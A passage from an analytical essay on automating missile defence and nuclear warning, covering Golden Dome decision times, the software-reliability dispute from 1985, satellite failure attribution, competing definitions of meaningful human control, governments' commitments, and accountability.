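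The AI should also run silently alongside the existing system for a long time before anyone relies on it. That would reveal many everyday errors, but it could not establish the low error rate that nuclear warning needs. To show with 95% confidence that the software falsely reports an attack in no more than one in a million ten-minute periods, testers would have to watch it for 57 years without a single false report. They could shorten the wait by replaying recordings at high speed, but only for the sensors and conditions that the recordings cover.

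## How far space defence leaves time for a human check

By Blair's account, American warning teams have about three minutes after first detecting a missile to report their initial level of confidence in the warning. Some intercontinental missiles burn for less than three minutes. To hit one of these missiles in its boost phase, a defence has to find it, work out its course, choose a weapon and fire before the warning teams would have finished their first assessment.

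People who protect satellites may have longer to think, but they have to work out what has happened to a machine that nobody can inspect in person.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

Golden Dome is a planned American shield against missile attack. President Trump ordered it in January 2025 and asked for interceptors in orbit that would destroy missiles soon after launch by colliding with them. The shield would also connect existing systems such as Patriot and Aegis, so that any sensor could direct any weapon.

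General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, plans to build it in two stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first should combine existing systems by 2028 to protect against states such as North Korea and against a surprise attack on national leaders. The second would add newer technology by 2035. Officials were still giving those dates in November 2026, but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that senators object to how the Pentagon wants to pay for the programme. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would do what Trump ordered.

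The orbiting interceptors are the least certain part. Twelve companies are building prototypes, and in August they passed the first of four rounds of tests, which covered designs and components. Flight tests start in 2027. In Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026), Guetlein says he will decide on production only after the fourth round, and only if the interceptors are affordable. Any timeline for them is therefore an estimate, because they are not yet in service and may never be.

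### Counting the seconds

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) models an attack by two North Korean missiles, one solid-fuel and one liquid-fuel. The times below are in seconds after launch.

| Step | Solid fuel | Liquid fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missile | 30 | 45 |
| Software can first choose an interceptor and aim it | 45 | 65 |
| Interceptor fires, if a person has 30 seconds to decide | 75 | 95 |
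| Last useful moment to hit the missile | 145–165 | 260–285 |
| Engines burn out | 170 | 289 |

Detection takes this long partly because cloud can hide the missile until it has climbed about seven kilometres. The software must then track the missile for another 15 or 20 seconds to estimate where it will be and which interceptor can reach it. Hitting the missile by the earlier of the two limits would protect the whole country, while hitting it by the later one would leave Alaska and northern cities unprotected.

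The software also has to classify the rocket, and at 45 seconds it has little data to use. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, calculates that a solid-fuel missile rises and travels less than ten kilometres between 30 and 45 seconds. By 75 seconds it has gone about 70 kilometres and its first stage has burned out, which confirms what kind of fuel it uses. Waiting another 30 seconds would therefore give the software better evidence and give a person time to think.

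The physicists call this pause decision time, meaning extra time to judge whether the object is an intercontinental missile, some other missile or a trick, and whether the defence itself is working properly. The farther the interceptor has to fly, the less decision time there is. The study assumes that the interceptor reaches four kilometres a second. If it accelerates to that speed at ten times the force of gravity and flies in a straight line, it would need about 70 seconds to cover 200 kilometres, 120 seconds for 400 and 170 seconds for 600. A person could use the rest of the available time for those checks on the object and the defence.

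| Distance to fly | Solid fuel, whole country defended | Solid fuel, north left out | Liquid fuel, whole country defended | Liquid fuel, north left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km | 30 s | 50 s | 125 s | 150 s |
| 400 km | too late | 0 s | 75 s | 100 s |
| 600 km | too late | too late | 25 s | 50 s |

"Too late" means the interceptor could not arrive in time even if the software fired it at once. In the most favourable case, a person has two and a half minutes.

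Better sensors could add to these figures. Williams and Dahlgren (2022), in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, compare two decades of studies and find that estimates of the tracking delay alone vary by tens of seconds. They expect sharper infrared sensors and faster image processing to shorten the delays. But Wright cites Defense Department studies which found that designers could build a long-range missile that burns out in less than a minute. If the software needed 45 seconds to aim and the interceptor had to strike five seconds before burnout, the interceptor would have at most ten seconds to fly, which is too short at any level of automation.

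Thirty seconds is long enough for an operator to notice that a test is running, or that a foreign space agency has announced a launch from that site, if the information is already on the screen. It is probably too short to telephone a radar site, and the radar might not be able to detect the missile yet. Any independent evidence would therefore have to be in front of the operator before the launch.

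An officer has far more time later in the flight. A warhead from North Korea coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and the interceptors already based in Alaska and California attack it then. The officer could consult other sensors and people before firing them. But a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead in space, so the extra minutes may not help anyone tell them apart. Avoiding decoys is the main reason for attacking during the boost phase, when a person has the least time.

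### What thirty seconds would cost

Putting more interceptors in orbit can allow more time for a decision. An interceptor that fires later cannot fly as far before the missile is out of reach, so the interceptors have to be closer together. The American Physical Society estimates that a system that fired almost automatically would need at least 1,600 interceptors to have one within reach of a single solid-fuel missile from North Korea. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision raises the number to 3,600. For ten missiles launched together, it rises from 16,000 to 36,000.

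The budget office assumes that each interceptor satellite costs $22 million and lasts five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. At that price, with one interceptor on each satellite, 30 seconds of decision time against one missile would cost $44 billion every five years, or about $1.5 billion a second. Against ten missiles it would cost $440 billion. The two studies assume different designs, so these sums are only a rough guide, but they show why the planners of a programme already short of money would be tempted to drop the pause for a human check.

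Waiting the same 30 seconds would take far fewer extra interceptors against one liquid-fuel missile, only 100 on top of 400. However, North Korea already has solid-fuel missiles.

### Choosing a level of automation

On 11 August 2026 Guetlein told an industry conference that operators would be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated". He expected them to use more as a battle sped up, because events would move faster than people could.

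A setting like this makes sense for the shield as a whole. An officer might approve each shot at a warhead in mid-flight while letting software handle a large salvo of missiles. But for boost-phase interceptors, whoever decides how many to buy will already have made much of the choice. If the United States deployed 1,600 interceptors and an operator wanted 30 seconds to think, the system would have fewer than half of the 3,600 it needed. The operator could still select "none", but that would switch off part of the defence, because at many moments no interceptor would be close enough to reach the missile in time.

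Guetlein's expectation also means that automation would be highest when the data were most confusing and officers were most ready to believe in an attack. A heavy attack is a good reason to automate, but a tense week in which nobody has fired is a poor one. It would be safer if full automation required evidence of an actual attack and lapsed after a few hours.

Other people involved describe a smaller role for operators. Dan Wald, director of artificial intelligence at Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the 12 contractors in the competition, spoke of "moving the human from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop' for fire control". Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports that he expected software to recommend interceptions and cut the number of people needed from a dozen to two. In Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome 'affordability' hurdle, DoD needs acquisition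 reform, AI*, Marcia Holmes, Guetlein's deputy, described AI that would quickly "present options to decision-makers". Her wording suggests that people would still choose, but a person with only ten seconds to do so would mostly be accepting the options the AI had selected.

A human operator who is "on the loop" needs time to stop the machine. Designers could provide some by letting the operator call off an interception after the machine has fired the interceptor. If the interceptor flew for 100 seconds, the operator could order it to miss during most of that time, while the tracking of the target improved. A false alarm would then usually waste one interceptor and leave a temporary gap in the defence. This would work only if the radio link survived jamming, and an enemy who saw the interceptor leave its orbit would not know that the operator might still call it off.

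### Authorising a shot in advance

When there is no time for a person to approve a shot, commanders can use advance authorisation. They decide beforehand what the software may fire at, from which areas and in what circumstances, and the software applies those rules when a launch occurs. *Decisions without deciders*, a 2026 essay in The Space Review, describes space systems that already act within milliseconds on rules written months earlier, such as those for who keeps their bandwidth in a crisis.

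A commander can check a good deal before a launch. The launch zones are marked on a map, staff can confirm that the list of announced space launches is up to date, and test results show how the sensors and interceptors have performed. Engineers can also replay recordings of past launches and count how many would have triggered a shot under the rule. If none of 1,000 harmless launches triggered a shot, the true rate of mistaken shots would be below about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 such launches a year, that could still mean a mistake every three or four years.

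Nobody can know beforehand what a particular rocket will carry, where it will go or whether a sensor will fail. A rule based on the rocket's target would have to wait, because early tracking hardly shows where it is heading. A rule that didn't wait would have to rely heavily on the launch site, which can mislead because the same country may launch both missiles and satellites. North Korea, for example, put a reconnaissance satellite into orbit in November 2023. An enemy who worked out the rule could also launch cheap rockets to use up the few interceptors within range.

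Advance authorisation therefore lets people verify the rule but not the event. Unlike with a rushed approval, commanders can take months over it and ask sceptics to attack it. They could also limit the approval, for instance to three shots at launches from one region within the next 12 hours. The Space Review essay recommends that the software record what data it had, how it scored the alternatives and which version of the model was running. Such a record cannot stop a mistaken shot, but people could use it to correct the rule before the next one.

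### The dispute over untested software

All this assumes that the software will apply the rule correctly in its first real battle. Computer scientists argued about that in the 1980s, when President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative proposed a similar shield. In June 1985 David Parnas, a leading software engineer, resigned from a panel advising the programme on computing. He explained why in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

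Parnas began by arguing that tests reveal less about software than about most other engineered products. A slightly heavier lorry puts slightly more strain on a bridge, so engineers can test a few loads and predict the rest. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and one wrong digit can change its behaviour completely, so its success in some cases is little evidence that it will work in others. In practice, he argued, people come to trust large programs by using them, finding the faults and fixing them. The shield's first real use would be in a nuclear war. The programmers could only guess which missiles and decoys the enemy would choose, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct a mistake.

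Most of the panel disagreed. Their report, the Eastport study, accepted that one tightly coordinated system would be too hard to build and test. They proposed battle stations that could each fight largely on their own, so that engineers could test a few together and infer how hundreds would behave. Other defenders pointed to the American telephone network, which was huge, run by software and very reliable.

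Parnas replied that stations which had to share data would not be independent. Identical stations would also run identical software, so they would all have the same flaws and could fail together. The telephone network had become reliable through decades of daily use, with nobody trying to destroy it. Even so, in January 1990 a fault in one software update caused failures that spread from switch to switch and disrupted AT&T's long-distance service for about nine hours.

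A later case supports both sides. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours, long enough for a small timing error to grow until the radar looked in the wrong place for an Iraqi missile. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. Programmers had already found the fault through use in the field, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. Parnas had said that software becomes reliable in this way, through use and correction. The case also shows that a defence with a serious flaw can still be useful and can be fixed if the war lasts long enough, but a half-hour war would leave no time for the repair.

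Parnas was right that nobody could justify high confidence in such a shield, but it doesn't follow that the shield would fail. His argument is also much stronger about the risk of missing a real attack than about the risk of firing by mistake. Engineers cannot rehearse an attack by hundreds of missiles with unknown decoys, but they can run the software for years on every space launch and missile test, without any power to fire, and count how often it would have fired by mistake.

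The first large Golden Dome tests were closer to what the Eastport study proposed. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, said they checked the software and new links between sensors and weapons on a larger scale than any earlier tests (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). Holmes said in November that the command-and-control system had "passed with flying colors", but officials have released few details. Methods for proving that a program meets its specification have improved greatly since 1985, but a proof still cannot establish that the specification describes the missile an enemy will build.

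### Three mistakes and what they cost

People who accept automatic interception usually reject automatic nuclear launch, largely because the consequences of error differ. If a defence system fired at a rocket carrying a satellite, it would destroy an expensive machine. If it fired at a crewed Chinese or Russian rocket, it could kill three astronauts. The American Physical Society estimates that a real warhead could kill a million people if the defence let it through to a large city. A nuclear response to a false alarm would kill at least that many and probably bring a nuclear attack in return.

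Suppose, as before, that the starting chance of an attack is one in a million, and that a mistaken interception is a thousandth as bad as a missed warhead. Under the formula for how much evidence is needed before acting, firing a perfect interceptor would require a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, roughly what one good sensor provides. If the interceptor hit only half of its targets, firing would do half as much good, so the required ratio would be 2,000. Both are far below the million or more that a nuclear launch would need.

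Objectors answer that a mistaken interception could do far more harm than the loss of a rocket, because the rocket's owner might take it for the start of a war. If the mistake had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a nuclear war, and that war would be 100 times as bad as one missed warhead, the mistake would on average be as bad as the missed warhead. The required ratio would then rise from 1,000 to a million, the same as for a nuclear launch. Much of the disagreement is about the probability of war, which nobody can measure. It would be higher in a crisis than on a quiet day. It would matter much less once missiles were landing, which is the strongest argument for Guetlein's fully automatic setting.

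Even a successful interception can be dangerous, because hitting a booster may leave the warhead intact. A North Korean warhead that fell short of the United States could explode in China, Russia or Canada. Interceptors in orbit could also attack satellites. Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* quotes Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, who thinks that deploying them would cross "a red line" and that other countries might follow. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) expect Russia and China to find effective countermeasures and to respond in destabilising ways.

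Automatic defence could also affect the nuclear decision that people want to keep in human hands. A president who heard that interceptors had fired might take this as confirmation of an attack. But if the software had fired because of the same satellite track that produced the warning, the firing would add no evidence. Warning crews would need to report it as a result of that track, not as a second source.

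### Why a satellite has gone silent

An enemy planning to launch missiles would have a reason to disable satellites first. Wright points out that cheap short-range rockets could destroy some of the interceptors just before they passed over a launch site, opening a gap in the defence. Other interceptors would move in to fill the gap in about 200 seconds, according to the American Physical Society. An operator who lost contact with several satellites might therefore have only minutes to decide whether missiles were about to follow.

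The operator would start with telemetry, the readings a satellite sends about its temperature, power, position and equipment. If the readings have stopped, the last ones may still help, and so may radars, telescopes and neighbouring satellites.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Debris | Sudden change of orbit or spin, new fragments on radar | Many damaging fragments are too small to track |
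| Solar weather | High radiation readings, faults on other satellites in similar orbits | An attacker could wait for a solar storm |
| Malfunction | Readings that drifted beforehand, the same fault on satellites of the same design | A cyberattack can imitate a fault |
| Radio interference | Signals lost on one frequency or over one region while the satellite stays healthy | Interference is often accidental |
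| Physical attack | A rocket or another satellite approaching beforehand, laser light on a sensor | Satellites also approach each other for harmless reasons |

Telemetry is sometimes nearly enough to explain a satellite failure. When an American military weather satellite broke up in February 2015, its last readings included a sudden rise in temperature in the power system, which pointed to the battery. Other failures are never fully explained. The communications satellite Intelsat 29e began leaking fuel in April 2019 and was soon lost. After more than three months with its telemetry, investigators could only narrow the cause to either a tiny meteoroid or a wiring flaw combined with an electrical discharge during solar activity. Neither possible cause was an attack, but nobody could have told a commander on the morning of the failure what had happened.

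Several failures at once are more suspicious than one. Suppose each of six satellites has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going silent on a given day. If the failures are independent, two would fail on the same day about once in 180 years. But a solar storm or a bad software update can disable several satellites together, so the operator has to rule those out before treating the coincidence as evidence of an attack.

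On 23 May 1967, American missile-warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain seemed to be jammed at the same time. Commanders could have mistaken this for the start of a Soviet attack, and the Air Force began preparing aircraft. Its solar forecasters then reported that a powerful eruption on the sun was flooding the radars with radio noise. Their observations were independent of the radars and arrived in time to change the outcome, so this was real verification, even though nobody could have examined the source of the interference. The check was possible because the Air Force had recently begun forecasting solar activity.

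Software could combine this kind of evidence faster. In December 2026 the Space Force and the Defense Innovation Unit chose three companies to link separate space and ground systems, and one of them plans to build a common picture using AI-driven analysis, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort* (2026). That picture could let an operator see at once whether neighbouring satellites had the same fault. The operator would still need to be able to see the solar readings and the telemetry separately, as with fused missile-warning data.

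Identifying who attacked a satellite system can take much longer than confirming that an attack happened. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used the KA-SAT communications satellite. The satellite was unharmed, and the timing made Russia the obvious suspect. The United States, Britain and the European Union formally blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days later. Governments may have been confident well before they said so publicly, but no investigation of this sort can be completed in 200 seconds.

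Operators can protect themselves before they know who is responsible. They can switch to another satellite, move the ones that remain, ask radar crews to watch the gap and tell nuclear command that a missing infrared signal no longer means anything there. Most of these steps are easy to reverse if the cause turns out to be a faulty battery. A strike on a suspected attacker is hard to reverse, and a commander who orders one within minutes will usually be guessing who the attacker is.

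## When a human decision counts as meaningful control

A commander who has only minutes to guess who attacked a satellite is making a human decision, and so is an officer who approves a warning they cannot check. Whether either of them is in control depends on how strictly control is defined, and campaigners, philosophers and military researchers disagree about that.

An imaginary case makes their accounts easier to compare. An officer in a warning centre has one display, which combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single line of text: an attack is under way, with 94% confidence. The officer can't see the separate readings and has 60 seconds to approve or refuse the report. An approved report goes to senior commanders, while a refused one is held until another centre has examined the data. Officers face no punishment for refusing.

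### Three accounts of control

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, is usually credited with bringing the phrase "meaningful human control" into diplomacy in 2013. Its argument starts from the premises that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantial sense. In 2016 the organisation set out what else meaningful control requires. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user must have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context, be able to judge and intervene in time, and be accountable.

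The officer in the example fails this test because the display gives only a conclusion to agree with. Sixty seconds may be long enough to judge a warning, and if the display also showed that a working radar had detected nothing where it should have detected missiles, the officer could have enough time and information to make an informed refusal. Article 36 was writing about people who use weapons, so applying its test to a warning officer is a stretch, but the fire-button premise fits this officer very well.

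The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different account in 2018, adapting a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action when it comes from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for control of a machine. The first, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

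One can test for tracking by changing a relevant fact and asking whether the outcome would change too. Suppose commanders have good reason to distrust any satellite report that radar ought to confirm but doesn't. If engineers have programmed the software to hold back such reports, the system responds to that reason even though the officer never sees it. A general who studied the test results and approved the software could satisfy the tracing condition. On this account, the 60-second case could count as meaningful control although the officer verifies nothing.

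That result is surprising but not absurd. A passenger lift is under human control because engineers and inspectors understand it, and nobody expects the passengers to check the cable. But a warning system has to respond to facts its designers may not have thought of. Until the false alarm of 1983, the designers of the Soviet software might reasonably have believed it tracked the right facts. A large learned model also makes tracing harder, because even its engineers may not fully understand what it can do.

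The answer can also depend on what counts as part of the system. In November 1979, NORAD's computer responded to a test scenario rather than to real missiles. The computer alone failed the tracking condition, but the wider system met it because it included officers who could check the satellites and radars. Removing those separate readings might make the wider system less responsive to the facts without changing the software's accuracy.

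Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, the most recent of the three accounts, would drop the word "control". They argue that control assumes a simple machine under close supervision and becomes a constraint as machines act more independently. They draw on Australian military doctrine, which treats command as a combination of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out particular activities. Under mission command, an approach with roots in the Prussian army, a commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and leaves subordinates to work out the details.

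In the 60-second case, the person in command would be whoever decided how many false reports to tolerate in exchange for a fast warning. The officer is a subordinate who applies that decision and is supposed to show what the doctrine calls disciplined initiative. Petrov arguably did so when he refused to pass on a report of five missiles. An officer who sees only the fused display is also allowed to show initiative, but has hardly any information to base it on.

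Mission command also depends on trust, which Australian doctrine ties to competence in the assigned task. Commanders can come to trust software by seeing it detect test launches, but it has no record of recognising a nuclear attack. Hepworth and colleagues judge that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts. Nuclear forces also go to great lengths to stop subordinates from launching a weapon on their own initiative. The proposal therefore seems better suited to a commander directing a group of drones than to nuclear command, though it would be useful to have commanders record how much risk of a false warning they have accepted.

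### Control in advance or at the moment of action

These accounts reflect a dispute about when people have to exercise control. Some argue that people can do so beforehand, through design, testing and rules. In 2015 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre included design, testing and operator training in their definition of meaningful human control, along with informed decisions by the operator. American diplomats have long argued that a commander can exercise judgement by choosing when and where to use a well-tested weapon, without directing each shot.

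This view has good practical grounds. People who write a rule in peacetime have time to find its flaws, while people in a crisis may be tired, frightened or badly informed. The captain of the Vincennes made his decision at the moment of action, and the ship still shot down an airliner. In boost-phase defence, a rule approved in advance may be the only form of control fast enough.

Others hold that nothing can replace human judgement at the moment of action. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that nobody may delegate the authority to kill to an automated process, because a person has a duty to consider each case before taking a life. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants binding rules to protect human control over the use of force, a call it repeated in *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

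This position combines a claim about accuracy with a claim about morality. The claim about accuracy is that a person may notice something the designers did not foresee. To do so, the person needs evidence that the software lacks or has misread. The solar forecasters had such evidence in 1967, but the officer with the fused display does not.

The moral claim does not depend on accuracy, because someone might still owe the victims a considered decision even if software made fewer mistakes. That duty would be much stronger for a president who orders a nuclear strike than for an officer who passes on a report. But a president with seven minutes to review other people's conclusions can hardly make a considered decision, so anyone who takes the moral claim seriously should also object to procedures that allow so little time.

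Rules set in advance can protect human judgement later, as Strategic Air Command's revised instructions did after the false alarms of 1980. A rule against launching on warning would protect a president's judgement in the same way. Design can also take judgement away. In the 60-second case, whoever decided to hide the separate readings has had more influence over the warning than the officer who approves it.

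### What governments have promised

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed, according to the White House, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement and not a treaty, and it gave neither country a way to check on the other. It also covers only the decision, and a president who took ten seconds to approve an AI system's recommendation, on the basis of an AI system's warning, would still have made the decision.

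The American defence act for fiscal 2025 is narrower still. It sets a national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and the safeguards it names are the functioning of the weapons, the validation of orders and the human actions that carry out a president's decision. A false warning could lead to a disastrous order without weakening any of these safeguards. In 2023 several members of Congress proposed a stronger law, which would have barred spending on autonomous nuclear launch without meaningful human control, but that Congress did not pass it.

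The United States, Britain and France went further in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review of the same year contains a similar commitment. The word "informing" extends the commitment to warning and advice. But the three governments did not define which actions are critical. One of them could argue that filtering out false tracks is not critical, since a person sees the tracks that remain. They also did not define "involvement", so the officer with the fused display would count as involved.

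The 2023 update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as "appropriate" under the directive depends on the circumstances. The directive applies only to weapons, so an orbiting interceptor would presumably have to comply, but missile-warning software would not.

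On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution proposed by Mexico, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, member states demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems until the world eliminates nuclear weapons. This wording covers the systems as well as the decision to use the weapons. It would include warning sensors if a government counts them as part of its command system, as the United States generally does.

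The United Nations vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, so no nuclear-armed state supported the text.

These votes don't reliably show what each government thinks about human control. The United States, Britain and France opposed a demand that resembles their own 2022 promise, and China abstained a year after Xi endorsed human control of the decision. American diplomats explained their vote against a separate resolution on military AI by saying they would reject any UN effort "to assert control over AI". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the American vote on nuclear command as part of the same outlook. Some nuclear-armed states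 may also have disliked the reference to eliminating their weapons.

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

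| Text | What it covers | Warning and advice |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered |
| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | Weapons, validation of orders, carrying out the president's decision | Not covered |
| US, British and French promise, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Covered if "critical" |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 update | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Not covered |
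| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Covered if part of those systems |

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which members can add protocols on particular weapons. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a new treaty. Instead, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument". States will then decide whether it should be legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

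Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that the text was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. The final text asks the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

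On 29 October, 163 countries had voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee for the convention to move on to negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists five votes against, from the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. But the convention works by consensus, so one government can block the rest. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law was enough.

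The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while campaigners saw it as another delay. The wording advanced slightly. The experts previously had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), and they now have to produce the instrument itself. Because the veto remains, the new task makes a binding treaty possible but not much more likely.

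Even a strong treaty would have done little for the officer with the fused display, because the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, and a warning system does not engage targets. Hepworth and colleagues note that the expert group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase could be used to justify almost any arrangement unless the group specifies the information and time that sound human judgement requires. If it does, the talks might help indirectly, since nuclear commands could borrow the standard.

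### Making the promises testable

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A safeguard is testable only if an inspector can find that it is missing. "A human stays in the loop" is hard to test because the 60-second officer satisfies it. It is much easier to test whether the officer can see each sensor's reading and status before approving a report.

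An inspector should also ask what happens if the officer doesn't answer within 60 seconds. If the report goes forward anyway, the officer has only a veto, and an officer who faints has in effect approved it. If the report stops, an officer who faints could block a true warning. Nuclear planners face this tension everywhere, because they want weapons that always work when a president orders their use and never work otherwise. A fail-safe design goes into a safe state when something breaks, but planners must first decide which failure they consider safer. For a warning, one sensible answer would be to pass the report to a second centre, marked as unchecked.

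Fail-safe reviews examine such questions. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered an independent review of safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick. In the defence act for fiscal 2022, Congress required another review, covering nuclear weapons, their command systems and missile warning. NTI, whose co-founder Sam Nunn pressed for such reviews when he was a senator, wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct its own.

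A national review lets a government have its system checked without showing its secrets to an enemy. Reviewers with security clearances can examine thresholds, software and exercise records that no treaty inspector would see. But a review covers a system only as it is at the time, and engineers can change the software a week later. Reviews would offer more protection if certain changes, such as hiding a sensor reading or letting a report go forward without approval, automatically triggered a new review.

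Risk frameworks are meant to fill this gap by applying the same questions to each new tool. After its 2025 workshop, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Pentagon, Strategic Command and the agency responsible for American warheads write a common framework for assessing AI in nuclear command. Its concerns included automation bias, software vulnerabilities that an enemy could exploit, and damage to a country's ability to retaliate after an attack.

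A common framework would make it harder for one office to approve a tool that another would reject, but it could create false precision. An assessor who multiplies the probability of a false nuclear warning by the harm it would cause needs a probability that nobody knows, and could get almost any result by changing the estimate. The framework would work better as a set of conditions that a tool must meet, with a named official who can reject the tool.

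Inspectors could use one of those conditions to measure whether human approval means anything. Suppose they insert 50 realistic simulated attacks and 50 simulated false alarms into a year of exercises. If crews approve 48 of the attacks and 46 of the false alarms, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.04, so it provides almost no evidence that an attack is real. If they approve 45 attacks and 5 false alarms, the ratio is 9. The second result would still be imprecise, since the true approval rate for false alarms could be from about 3% to 22%. But it would be clearly different from the first, and governments could see the difference without first agreeing on a philosophy of control.

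If the software gave real and false attacks the same 94%, crews with the fused display would score close to one. The remedy would be to change the display rather than add training.

Competition could still weaken any of these measures. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) warns that fear of falling behind could push the five recognised nuclear powers to adopt AI before anyone has verified its reliability. A government is less likely to hold back a new tool for a year of exercises if it believes its rival is not waiting.

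### What an outside party could confirm

Outsiders can learn a good deal about their own country's systems if the law gives them access, as the two senators and the congressional auditors did after the false alarms of 1980. Auditors today could check whether an officer's display shows each sensor's data separately, read the exercise results and interview crews. They would have more trouble examining AI that shapes intelligence before it reaches the warning centre, because that software may belong to an agency outside their audit.

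A foreign government could confirm far less. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether a person approved a warning or what information that person had. Software is also easy to change and hide. An operator could switch the Defense Innovation Unit's proposed software to an automatic setting the day after a foreign inspector saw it running with a person in the loop.

Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. A matching code at the next visit would show that the same program was still installed, but not whether someone had changed the settings or whether a different program was preparing its inputs. The first inspection would be an even greater obstacle, because a rival who studied the warning software could learn how to deceive it.

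Foreign observers could more realistically watch a demonstration on a training console. The host would present a false attack, and the observers would see what information the crew received and what happened when someone refused to approve it. The observers could not be sure that the real centre worked the same way, but the host would at least have committed itself to a specific procedure. At present, a government can promise human control without describing any procedure.

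Sharing evidence may be easier to confirm than sharing software. For about three weeks around the start of the year 2000, Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado and watched American missile-warning data, in case the date change caused computer faults. In June 2000, their governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow to exchange such data, but it never opened. Each side could have checked the other's launch reports against its own sensors to find out whether the arrangement was working. An operator who doubted a warning could also have asked what the other country's satellites had detected, because a fault in the operator's own computers could not have affected that evidence.

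## Who is accountable when the operator could not check

It is hard to fairly blame an officer for approving a false warning if the display showed only a conclusion and the officer had 60 seconds to accept or reject it, because rejecting it would have depended more on luck than on judgement. The officer is still easy to blame, since the log shows who approved the warning and when. But the people who chose the display, set the time limit and acted on the report may not have the same excuse.

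People who demand accountability can want different things. Moral blame depends on what a person knew and could have done. A criminal conviction requires an offence and, for most war crimes, proof of a guilty state of mind. The military can discipline people for carelessness alone. In 2016 the US military disciplined 16 people over an air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, but said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. A state can owe compensation even if none of its officials deserves blame, and a government can owe victims and citizens an explanation whether or not anyone did wrong.

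### The responsibility gap

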